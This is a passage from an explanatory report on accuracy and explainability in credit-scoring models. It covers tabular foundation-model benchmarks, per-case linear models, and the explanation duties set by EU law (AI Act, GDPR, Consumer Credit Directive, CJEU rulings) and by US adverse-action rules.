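Tabular foundation models have overtaken boosted trees as the strongest black boxes on most of these benchmarks. Developers train such a model once, often entirely on artificial tables that a program generates from random cause-and-effect rules. A lender can then score an applicant without training a model on its own data. It gives the network its past customers' files and outcomes along with the applicant's file, and the network returns a probability. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one such network, released in September, that has 220 million parameters and accepts tables of up to a million rows.

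Such a model is harder to document than boosted trees because the lender never fits its own formula, so it has no coefficients or trees to show an auditor. Each prediction also depends on the files of past customers that the lender supplies, and changing those files can change the decision even though the network stays the same.

Benchmarks rank these models with Elo ratings, as in chess. A gap of 400 points means the higher-rated model should win on about ten datasets for every one it loses. On TabArena, Prior Labs reports 1,866 for TabPFN-3.5 and 1,404 for LightGBM, so TabPFN-3.5 should win about 93% of the time. The lead changes quickly. In May, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported that the best version of its model was more than 200 points ahead of every model outside the TabPFN family. By 31 October, two competitors, Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2, had overtaken the newer TabPFN-3.5, according to the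 rankings in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

Cheng and colleagues also give results for BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes harder tests, such as predicting for a hospital that was not in the training data. The last column of the table shows how much of each method's error, on average, one could avoid by using the best method for each dataset instead.

| Method | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Avoidable error, classification |
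|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tuned | 918 | 741 | 32% |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | 1,143 | 1,170 | 22% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,377 | 1,383 | 13% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,405 | 1,498 | 10% |

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the linear model on about 78% of classification datasets and 92% of regression datasets. An Elo rating doesn't account for the size of each win, so a lead of 0.001 in AUC counts as much as a lead of 0.1. The last column does, but it exaggerates small differences when all the models are nearly perfect. On TabArena's credit-card data, the foundation model TabICL shared the highest AUC, 0.788, which was only 0.003 above LightGBM and 0.005 above the EBM.

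Lending also differs from the tests on which foundation models do best, because a lender learns from past customers and decides about later ones, sometimes after the economy has changed. Prior Labs acknowledges that carefully tuned neural networks still did best on BeyondArena's tests of later cases, new groups and large tables. Below 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best competitors on later cases and new groups. A bank with millions of records therefore has less reason to expect a gain than a small clinic with a few thousand.

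### A new linear model for every case

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, propose a way to combine a foundation model with coefficients. Their October 2026 method, TICL³, fits a new linear model for each case. For a loan applicant, it would work like this:

1. The foundation model TabICLv2 predicts the outcome of every past customer, without seeing that customer's own outcome, and stores its internal description of each one.
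2. A linear model learns to imitate those predictions across all customers.
3. When someone applies, the program finds the 400 past customers whose internal descriptions are most similar to the applicant's.
4. A second linear model learns the errors that the first one makes on those 400, with more weight on the most similar.
5. The program adds the two sets of coefficients together and uses the result to score the applicant.

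TICL³ and LIME both fit a linear model around one case. In TICL³ that model makes the decision, so its coefficients explain the score exactly, whereas in LIME the black box still decides. Each feature's contribution to the TICL³ score is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

Eisenberg and colleagues tested the method on four collections of classification datasets, with at most 1,600 training rows per dataset. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions. CatBoost is another program for boosted trees.

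| Method | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TICL³ | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

TICL³ was more accurate than the boosted trees in all four collections and at most 1.6 percentage points behind the foundation model. Logistic regression did much worse here than in the January benchmark. One possible reason is that some of these datasets have more than two possible outcomes, while the classification datasets in the January benchmark had only yes-or-no outcomes.

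The coefficients explain only part of the decision. They account for the linear score, which the program then limits to between 0 and 1 and rescales to get probabilities. They don't show why the program chose those 400 customers or how it calculated the coefficients. A feature with a coefficient of zero can still affect the decision, because it may have influenced the choice of customers.

Advice based on the coefficients can also fail. Suppose an applicant's formula implies that cutting the debt ratio by 10 would bring approval. When the applicant returns with the lower ratio, the program may fit a different formula to different customers. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in a case can change the explanation substantially. The lender would have to run the altered file through the program to check the advice, as with any black box.

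On ten datasets, the shared linear model alone was right 76% of the time, and adding corrections for each case raised this to 90%. An auditor who read only the shared coefficients would therefore miss much of what the system does. In 44% of real cases, a faster version of the method gave no explanation at all, because every coefficient for the predicted outcome was zero.

On artificial data, the researchers knew which features had produced each outcome and could check whether the explanations found them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, TICL³ averaged 0.54 across four tasks. LIME averaged 0.71 when it explained the foundation model directly, and an approximate version of SHAP averaged 0.60. Eisenberg and colleagues argue that the LIME and SHAP explanations don't determine any prediction. This is a strong point in favour of TICL³ for a lender explaining a refusal, but a biologist looking for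 risk genes might prefer LIME.

### What one or two points mean for applicants

A difference of 0.01 in AUC is easier to judge when it is converted into decisions. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, and 1,000 of them would default. Suppose the scores of defaulters and repayers follow two bell curves of equal width, so that the AUC determines how much the curves overlap. The top and bottom rows of the table use the AUCs of LightGBM and the linear model on the credit-card data.

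| AUC | Defaulters approved, if the lender refuses 2,000 people | Repayers refused, if the lender refuses 2,000 people | Repayers refused, if the lender approves only 450 defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.785 | 450 | 1,450 | 1,450 |
| 0.775 | 466 | 1,466 | 1,557 |
| 0.765 | 482 | 1,482 | 1,667 |
| 0.745 | 512 | 1,512 | 1,892 |

If the lender always refuses 2,000 people, losing one point of AUC means approving 16 more defaulters and refusing 16 more people who would have repaid. Losing two points doubles both figures. Because the number of refusals is fixed, each additional defaulter the lender approves means refusing one more person who would have repaid.

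A weaker model hurts applicants much more if the lender won't accept more defaults, because the lender has to refuse more people overall to keep approved defaulters at 450. It then refuses 107 more good applicants if the model is one point weaker, 217 more if it is two points weaker, and 442 more if it uses the linear model instead of LightGBM. The EBM was only 0.002 behind LightGBM on that dataset, so using it would mean refusing about 20 more.

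The comparison can come out differently for real lenders. AUC averages over every possible cutoff, but a lender uses only one, so a model with a lower AUC may still make better decisions at that cutoff. Under Rudin's milder rule, a regulator would therefore learn more from counts of wrong decisions at the cutoff in use than from two AUCs. The AUC comparison also holds for future applicants only if their outcomes resemble those in the test data.

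The same arithmetic applies in medicine, but the errors cause different harm. If the 1,000 were seriously ill patients and the hospital could admit 2,000 people, a model one point worse would send 16 more of those patients home. Whether that is worse than risking an unnoticed error like the asthma rule depends on how likely such an error is, which no accuracy benchmark measures.

### Images, speech and free text

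These comparisons all use features that already have a meaning. A chest X-ray, by contrast, consists of millions of brightness values, and a coefficient for one pixel has no stable meaning because a patient who stands slightly to the left moves every organ to different pixels. Speech has the same problem, since starting a recording half a second later shifts every word to a different position in the data. A linear model on such raw values would be easy to write down but of little use.

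Analysts usually have a neural network convert the image or text into a list of numbers first. One benchmark that Prior Labs used combines tables with pictures or text, and its standard procedure for most models reduces each picture or passage to 30 such numbers. A linear model could use them, but its coefficients would refer to unnamed quantities, and the network that produced the numbers would still be a black box.

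Text is a partial exception. An analyst can count the words in a document and give each word a coefficient, so a reader can see which words raised the score. On a benchmark of tables containing names, addresses and short notes, weighted word counts worked better than the other ways tested of converting the text to numbers. But counts ignore word order, so "paid, not late" and "late, not paid" get the same score. A hospital or employer can also have people record meaningful features, such as the size of a shadow on an X-ray or years of experience from a CV. The clinical experts in the pneumonia project did this with X-ray findings. A readable model can use those features, but it loses any information people did not record.

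## What European Union law asks to be explained

European Union law leaves organisations to choose between accuracy and readability, because it doesn't prescribe any type of model for decisions about people. But three laws require explanations. The AI Act regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate products, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, and the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans other than mortgages.

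| Provision | Who has the duty | To whom | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 | Provider | Authorities | Technical documentation, including the system's logic |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Enough information to interpret the output |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, with the deployer | Staff who oversee the system | The means to understand and override it |
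| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisation that decides automatically | Person affected | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Same | Person affected | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Lender | Loan applicant | An explanation of the credit assessment, and a review |

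None of these provisions mentions regression, decision trees or neural networks. A lender may use a linear model or a black box, as long as it can give each audience the explanation that audience is entitled to.

### Documentation, instructions and oversight

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a scoring model from a software company is the deployer, and a bank that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

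Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into use. The documentation is for national authorities and the bodies that certify some systems. Under Annex IV, it must include, among other things, the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and how relevant its different parameters are.

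The loan formula's logic fits on one line, but the provider would still have to explain where the past cases came from and why it chose those three features. To show each feature's relevance, it should list standardised coefficients rather than raw ones. For boosted trees, a provider could describe the training method and add curves of each feature's average effect.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy, known risks and suitable input data. They must also describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so Article 13 probably does not oblige every provider to build an explanation function.

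Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system in use be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse it. Some of the experiments on apartment prices suggest that a table of coefficients may not be the best way to achieve this.

### The right to an explanation under Article 86

Unlike these three duties, Article 86 gives a refused applicant a direct right to an explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, that the European Parliament added this right late in the negotiations. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position had contained it.

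The right to an explanation applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Because the explanation only has to cover the main elements, the deployer probably doesn't have to disclose the whole calculation.

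Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, excluding critical infrastructure. It therefore covers credit, welfare, hiring and emergency triage, but not AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. A patient whose doctor relies on such a device to read a scan has no right to an explanation under this article.

Article 86 also covers decisions that are only partly automated. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, refer to decisions based mainly on an AI system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner read this as covering any use that can, by its nature, substantially influence the result. They also argue that a deployer of a high-risk system can't avoid the duty to explain by saying it used the system only for a minor step. This makes Article 86 most useful where an employee makes the final decision, as in Amsterdam's welfare checks.

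The right to an explanation in Article 86 has two weaknesses. First, people can ask for an explanation only if they know or suspect that an AI system was involved. Article 26(11) separately requires deployers to tell them, and Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that where there are objective signs of such a system, the organisation should have to give some account of how it decided. Second, Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. For a consumer loan, it may add little to the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

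### Automated decisions and consumer credit

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 still applies if a human merely approves whatever the computer proposes. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that the reviewer needs the training and authority to depart from the proposal.

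Article 15(1)(h) lets the person request meaningful information about the logic of such a decision, its significance and its expected consequences. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers rights whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The decision need not be solely automated, so these rights apply even if a loan officer makes it. Consumers can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also express their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay and, if it used automated processing,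 disclose that too. National laws implementing the directive have had to apply these rules since 20 November 2026.

The directive also restricts which features a model can use. Lenders must assess applicants from relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, in proportion to the loan. They may not use data from social networks or the sensitive categories of data that the GDPR protects, such as health or religion. A black box can comply if it uses only permitted features, but no scorecard, however readable, may give points for an applicant's social media contacts.

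### When a score is already a decision

Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies. An agency could argue that it only calculates the score and that the lender makes the decision. The lender could reply that it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score, leaving the applicant without an explanation from either.

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this question in case C-634/21 in December 2023. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the German credit agency SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but treated the features and their weights as trade secrets.

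The Court read "decision" broadly. It held that calculating a score is an automated decision by the agency if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, protection would have a gap, because the agency would not have to explain the logic behind the score and the lender generally wouldn't know it. The ruling prompted German lawmakers to draft a provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act.

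If the lender in the loan example refuses everyone below a certain agency score, the agency has made an automated decision. If the lender instead adds the score as a fourth feature and it rarely changes the outcome, the agency can argue that the lender doesn't draw strongly on it. The lender's own decision is still automated if no employee reviews the result, so the applicant can ask the lender about the logic behind it.

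Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, limited these requests on 11 June 2026. A man had asked a credit agency for his data in April 2021. The agency's records showed that a mail-order company had looked up his score two years earlier. Such companies use scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments, and they can refuse automatically. The data protection authority and a lower court both found that the agency had to give him information about the logic.

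The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the lower court's judgment because that court had not established that anyone had made a specific decision about the man. Article 15(1)(h) requires more than the possibility that a score influenced a decision. A person in Austria therefore can't use this provision to learn how an agency's score works before applying for a loan. They first need a decision, and may have to find out from the company whether it relied on the score.

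### Why a formula is not enough

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22) on what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, automatically assessed her creditworthiness. She wanted to know how the agency had reached its result.

The Court held that the person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied to their data to reach the particular result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The person has to be able to understand which of their data the system used and how, so that they can check the data and contest the decision. An organisation is not excused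 from this duty because its system is complicated.

The Court also suggested that a national court could accept an explanation that tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, though the organisation still has to explain the principles it applied.

Would the lender in the loan example comply by sending its coefficients? The Court objected to complex formulas, and this one has only three features. But a customer who receives "−2.0, 0.8, 0.03 and −0.10" can't work out the decision from those numbers alone. They also need to know the recorded data and the 40% limit, and that the formula produces log-odds. The ruling leaves the judgment in each case to national courts, but the likely answers look like this:

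| What the lender sends | Likely to comply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The four numbers in the formula | No | It doesn't connect the formula to the applicant's data |
| The formula, the applicant's data and the limit | Doubtful | It is complete, but few customers can use log-odds |
| The three facts used, how they counted, and the changes that would have led to approval | Probably | The applicant can check the facts and understand the result |
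| A test report with the model's AUC | No | It contains nothing about the applicant |

A letter of the third kind could say that the bank considered two missed payments, debts that take up 40% of income, and five years as a customer. The first two raised the estimated risk and the third lowered it. The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had missed one payment instead of two, had debts at 16% of income, or been a customer for 13 years.

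A lender with boosted trees could write nearly the same letter after running its model on altered copies of the file. The ruling therefore doesn't require a readable model, but a model with few features is convenient because three features are easier to explain concisely than the 518 in Blattner and colleagues' credit-card model.

Because a lender must explain what it actually applied, taking its reasons from a simple model that imitates the black box is also risky. A counterfactual that the lender has checked on the real model is safer. It is less clear how safe a SHAP value is, because it comes from the real model but an applicant could mistake it for advice about what to change.

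The agency in the Dun & Bradstreet case might not be able to write the whole letter either. It can work out how different data would have changed the score, but only the phone company knows which score it would have accepted.

### Trade secrets and what explanations reveal

Organisations often refuse to explain a score because the method is a trade secret. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice accepted that secrecy can limit what the person receives, but ruled that the organisation can't decide this itself. It has to give the allegedly secret information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected national rules, such as Austria's, that generally deny access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

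This procedure assumes that an organisation can explain a decision without revealing the model. That can be difficult for linear models. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single counterfactual can be enough to reconstruct a linear model's decision rule.

Suppose a customer asks for the smallest change to their file that would lead the loan formula to approve them, and the lender measures the size of a change by straight-line distance in the formula's units.

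| | Missed payments | Debt ratio (%) | Years with the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's file | 2 | 40 | 5 |
| Nearest file at the approval limit | 1.1329 | 39.9675 | 5.1084 |
| Change | −0.8671 | −0.0325 | +0.1084 |
| Change divided by the change in missed payments | 1 | 0.0375 | −0.125 |
| Coefficient divided by the coefficient for missed payments | 1 | 0.0375 | −0.125 |

The last two rows are identical. A linear model separates approvals from refusals with a flat boundary, and the shortest path to that boundary meets it at a right angle, in a direction that depends only on the coefficients. The new file lies on the boundary, so it shows where the limit is. Someone with this one answer could predict the lender's decision for every other applicant. They couldn't calculate anyone's probability of default, because multiplying all the coefficients and the limit by the same number leaves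 every decision unchanged.

Otto and colleagues assume that features can take any value, although a real applicant can't miss 1.13 payments. The number of counterfactuals needed also depends on how the lender measures distance. With measures that add up the separate changes, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, the proof needs up to one more counterfactual than there are features, or up to four for the loan formula. The number of queries doubles if the lender adds a safety margin so that a small difference in the file can't undo the approval.

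An applicant normally receives an explanation only of their own file, which limits what one person can learn. But even a letter that lists separate changes can reveal the relative weight of two factors. If an applicant is told that either a debt ratio 23.5 points lower or 7.05 more years with the bank would have led to approval, they can divide the first number by the second and find that a year counts 3.3 times as much as a percentage point of the debt ratio. If the lender rounds these changes up to 24 points and 8 years, the estimate falls to 3.0. Several customers could get closer to the true ratio by comparing their letters.

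Explanations can also reveal complex models. Otto and colleagues cite research showing that decision trees can be reconstructed exactly from counterfactuals. But the kind of explanation the Court suggested reveals a linear model unusually quickly, so a lender that uses a linear model should expect each good explanation to reveal some of it.

### Which methods suit which duty

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) compares the AI Act's duties with ten widely used methods of explaining black boxes. It first identifies the properties each duty requires.

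| Property of the explanation | Article 86 | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only features that affected the output | Required | Preferable | Required |
| Leaves out no feature that affected the output | Required | Required | Required |
| Covers the model's full reasoning | Not required | Required within reason | Required |
| Stays the same for similar cases | Required | Required | Required |
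| Resists manipulation | Partly required | Required | Required |
| Uses few features | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Gives fine detail | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Covers | One decision | Both | The whole model |

The demands on length and detail conflict. A list of three reasons suits a refused applicant but not an auditor, so one explanation can't serve every article. This is the researchers' reading of the Act, which contains no such list itself.

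Sovrano and colleagues then scored each method from 1 to 5 on each property. They used ChatGPT to propose the scores, checked them against the literature and changed every one. For Article 86, SHAP had the highest overall score, 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, scored 0.68. The ranking stayed the same when they varied the weight of the legal requirements by up to 0.2.

SHAP's lead depends on its perfect score for naming all the features that affected the output and no others. That score is generous, because SHAP is known to have trouble with correlated features. The study also didn't rate whether a method shows applicants what to change. SHAP is weak at this, and the Court of Justice considers that kind of information useful.

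DiCE, a method that generates counterfactuals, scored 0.67. It lost the most points on stability, where it got 1 out of 5, because its random searches can return different answers. A lender with a linear model doesn't need such a search. With full marks for stability, DiCE's score would be 0.84, higher than SHAP's.

The study left out models that serve as their own explanation, so it can't show whether a readable model would do better. Sovrano and colleagues also stress that a high score doesn't prove compliance. It mainly helps a provider decide which methods to try first.

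### Whether a scorecard is an AI system

The AI Act's duties apply only to AI systems, and a simple scorecard may not be one. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. A scorecard is therefore outside the Act if loan officers chose its points by hand.

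It is less clear whether a scorecard fitted to past borrowers counts as an AI system. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression". The Commission reasons that these systems can infer but don't go beyond basic data processing. The guidelines also exclude systems that make very simple predictions, such as forecasting a future price from the past average.

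The wording does not exempt every logistic regression, though some lenders might conclude that it does. It concerns systems that help with optimisation, such as a quick approximation of a slow physics simulation, whereas a credit scorecard predicts how people will behave. The scorecard's coefficients come from past data, and learning from data is one of the main ways a system can infer under the Act. A general exemption would also exclude much of the credit scoring that legislators listed in Annex III, because logistic regression is still the default method in regulated retail lending.

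On the other hand, Annex III covers only "AI systems" used for credit scoring, so the legislators may have meant to exclude older statistical methods. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the definition. A fitted scorecard is probably an AI system, but no clear rule says so, and a lender that treats it as one is being cautious. An explainable boosting machine is much more clearly an AI system.

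A model that meets the definition is very likely to be high-risk if it scores people's credit. According to the law firm William Fry, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system that assesses creditworthiness as high-risk whatever other functions it has. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, adds that having a human reviewer does not change the classification, because it depends on the system's intended purpose. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, as credit-scoring systems do.

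If the Court of Justice exempted scorecards, Articles 11, 13, 14 and 86 would not apply to lenders that use them. These lenders would still have to explain refusals, because the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive apply to automated processing of personal data, whether or not it counts as AI. The exemption would mostly affect documentation and oversight, which a badly made scorecard might need as much as a neural network does.

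### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. Articles 11, 13 and 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Article 86 still applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the third chapter and Article 86 is in the ninth. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* also shows this date.

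It is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The right covers decisions based on a high-risk system, but Article 6(2), which makes the systems listed in Annex III high-risk, doesn't apply until December 2027. One reading is that no system legally counts as high-risk under Annex III until then, so the right has nothing to apply to. This reading fits the wording of the Act better, since Article 86 requires a high-risk system as well as a listed use. The other reading is that the right can already apply, because Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III and that list already exists. The amending regulation doesn't resolve the question.

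Even on the second reading, people would have trouble using the right, because the duty in Article 26(11) to tell them that a high-risk system was involved is also postponed to December 2027. Until then, a rejected job applicant could ask for an explanation, but the employer wouldn't have to disclose that it had used such a system.

Providers also lack technical standards. European standards organisations are writing harmonised standards for the Act, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament and Council cited the late arrival of these standards and delays in setting up national authorities among their reasons for the postponement. Without the standards, a provider has to decide for itself what "sufficiently transparent" means in Article 13. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the duties on documentation,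 transparency and oversight, but the provision requiring those guidelines doesn't mention Article 86. Kowalski expected the final guidelines on high-risk classification by the end of 2026.

The GDPR may change too. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and Kowalski reported in August 2026 that the European Parliament was still considering them. For now, both Court of Justice rulings apply to the existing text.

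Some systems may avoid the AI Act's high-risk rules for much longer. Under Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system that was already on the market or in use before the new starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells just one copy of a scoring system to a bank in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to other banks without meeting the new requirements. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Before the postponement became final, Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* described this as a structural gap in the law, because a later starting date gives companies more time to put systems on the market under the old rules.

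A lender that adds new features or replaces a scorecard with boosted trees has probably made a significant change. Refitting the same three coefficients to newer customers is harder to classify, although it can change who gets a loan. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive have no exemption for older models, so a bank that keeps its scorecard unchanged for years still owes refused customers an explanation.

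## What United States credit law and rules elsewhere ask for

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, when statistical credit models were normally scorecards. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. Stated reasons make discrimination harder to hide and help applicants look for mistakes in their files. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed rules in Regulation B.

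### The adverse-action notice

A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice that either gives the reasons or tells the applicant that they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, the reasons must be the specific, principal ones for the refusal. Stating that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score is not enough.

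The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored. A lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with repayment is unclear. For example, if an application was denied mainly because of the age of the applicant's car, the lender must say so in the notice. The same would apply to a suppressor variable. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

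The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A lawful notice for the refused applicant in the loan example could consist of three phrases, such as "number of missed payments", "debt-to-income ratio" and "length of time as a customer". It could leave out which changes would have led to approval, although the European Court of Justice considers that information useful. It wouldn't have to state that the bank had recorded two missed payments, so the applicant might not notice that one of them was a mistake.

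A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score from an outside agency to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it. The limit rises to five if one of the factors is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant. These factors explain the agency's score, not the lender's decision, so under the commentary they cannot replace the lender's own reasons.

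### How the official methods use a scorecard

The commentary describes two methods for choosing the reasons, and allows any other that gives substantially similar results. Both methods select the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below the average for that factor. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark.

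In the points version of the loan formula, more points mean more risk, so an applicant falls behind by having extra points. The lender's past applicants averaged 0.5 missed payments, a debt ratio of 25 and 8 years with the bank. Suppose the applicants who narrowly passed averaged 1.2 missed payments, a debt ratio of 38 and 6 years with the bank. That gives them 15 points, just under the 16 at which the lender refuses a loan.

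| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Extra points | Average, narrow passes | Extra points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 16 | 4 | 12 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 12 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 11.4 | 0.6 |
| Years with the bank | −5 | −8 | 3 | −6 | 1 |

If the lender compares the refused applicant with all applicants, missed payments rank first among the reasons, followed by the debt ratio and then years with the bank. Years with the bank moves ahead of the debt ratio if the lender instead uses only people who narrowly passed, because they had almost as much debt as the refused applicant. A lender that listed only two reasons could therefore lawfully include or omit debt, depending on which comparison it used. The comparison with people who narrowly passed comes closer to explaining why the lender refused this person and not somebody else.

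Both methods need a separate score for each factor. Linear models provide one, as do generalised additive models without pairs, where the score is the height of the curve. Even one interaction means that part of the score belongs to two factors jointly. If the lender adds the term that multiplies missed payments by the debt ratio, the applicant gets 8 more points for the two together. The average applicant gets about 1.25 if the two features are unrelated, which leaves 6.75 extra points to assign. Depending on how the lender divides these, the debt ratio accounts for between 4.5 and 11.25 extra points, and the commentary has no rule for dividing them. Boosted trees can contain hundreds of such joint terms.

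### Reason codes for a black-box model

SHAP divides joint effects among the features, so a lender can use it to rank reasons for any model. The procedure usually goes like this:

1. Choose a comparison group, such as all past applicants or people who narrowly passed.
2. Calculate the refused applicant's SHAP values against that group.
3. Discard the features that lowered the risk and rank the rest.
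4. Translate the highest-ranked features into standard phrases, called reason codes, and print up to four of them.

For the loan formula, SHAP gives the same result as the official method when the comparison group is all past applicants. The SHAP values of 1.2, 0.45 and 0.3 are the 12, 4.5 and 3 extra points in the table, divided by ten. SHAP is therefore a natural way to extend the commentary to complex models. But a lender with a black box can't show that its reasons are "substantially similar" to those from the official methods, because those methods need a score for each factor and so give no result for a black box.

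The choice of comparison group also affects which reasons a lender gives. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, delinquency stopped being the main reason once they compared the applicant only with passing applicants who had similar delinquency histories. That group is narrower than either group in the commentary. A lender that used it would leave payment records out of the reasons it gives to people with bad ones.

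Grouping the features can also change the reasons. Suppose a model has six features that measure credit use slightly differently, each with a SHAP value of 0.15, and one for missed payments with a value of 0.4. If the lender ranks the features separately and gives the top four as reasons, missed payments come first, followed by three measures of credit use. If the lender adds up the six, credit use comes first with 0.9. A lender with a short linear model largely avoids this choice, because the model has few near-duplicate features to group.

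Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values can't in general show whether raising or lowering a feature would help. This matters less for these notices than for advice, because a notice doesn't have to contain that information. The disagreements that Krishna and colleagues found between explanation methods are more serious, because a lender could choose the least embarrassing list of reasons.

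### Reasons that people cannot act on

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argue that adverse-action notices and counterfactual explanations share a weakness. Both name a few features and leave out the rest, and people can act on them only if changing a feature corresponds to something they can do. Of the three features in the loan example, debt is the only one the applicant can work on now. They can't undo a missed payment that really happened, and they can become a customer of longer standing only by waiting.

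Even then, the notice may be poor advice. The lender can see from its data how widely debt ratios vary, but not how hard it would be for this applicant to lower theirs. Paying off a loan faster may mean going without something more important, and the lender may replace its model before the applicant returns. Barocas and colleagues also point out that lenders would need to know a great deal about applicants' lives to give realistic advice, so explanations meant to respect applicants' autonomy could justify more intrusion into their lives. The lender also decides which features to mention.

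Their objection is strong against treating the notice as a plan for getting a loan, but weaker against the notice's other purposes. An applicant can dispute a false record of a missed payment, even if a true one couldn't be changed. A reason that nobody can act on may also reveal discrimination. A lender that listed only the reasons people could act on would break the rule against omitting principal reasons. It could instead add a counterfactual to the notice.

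### The withdrawn circulars

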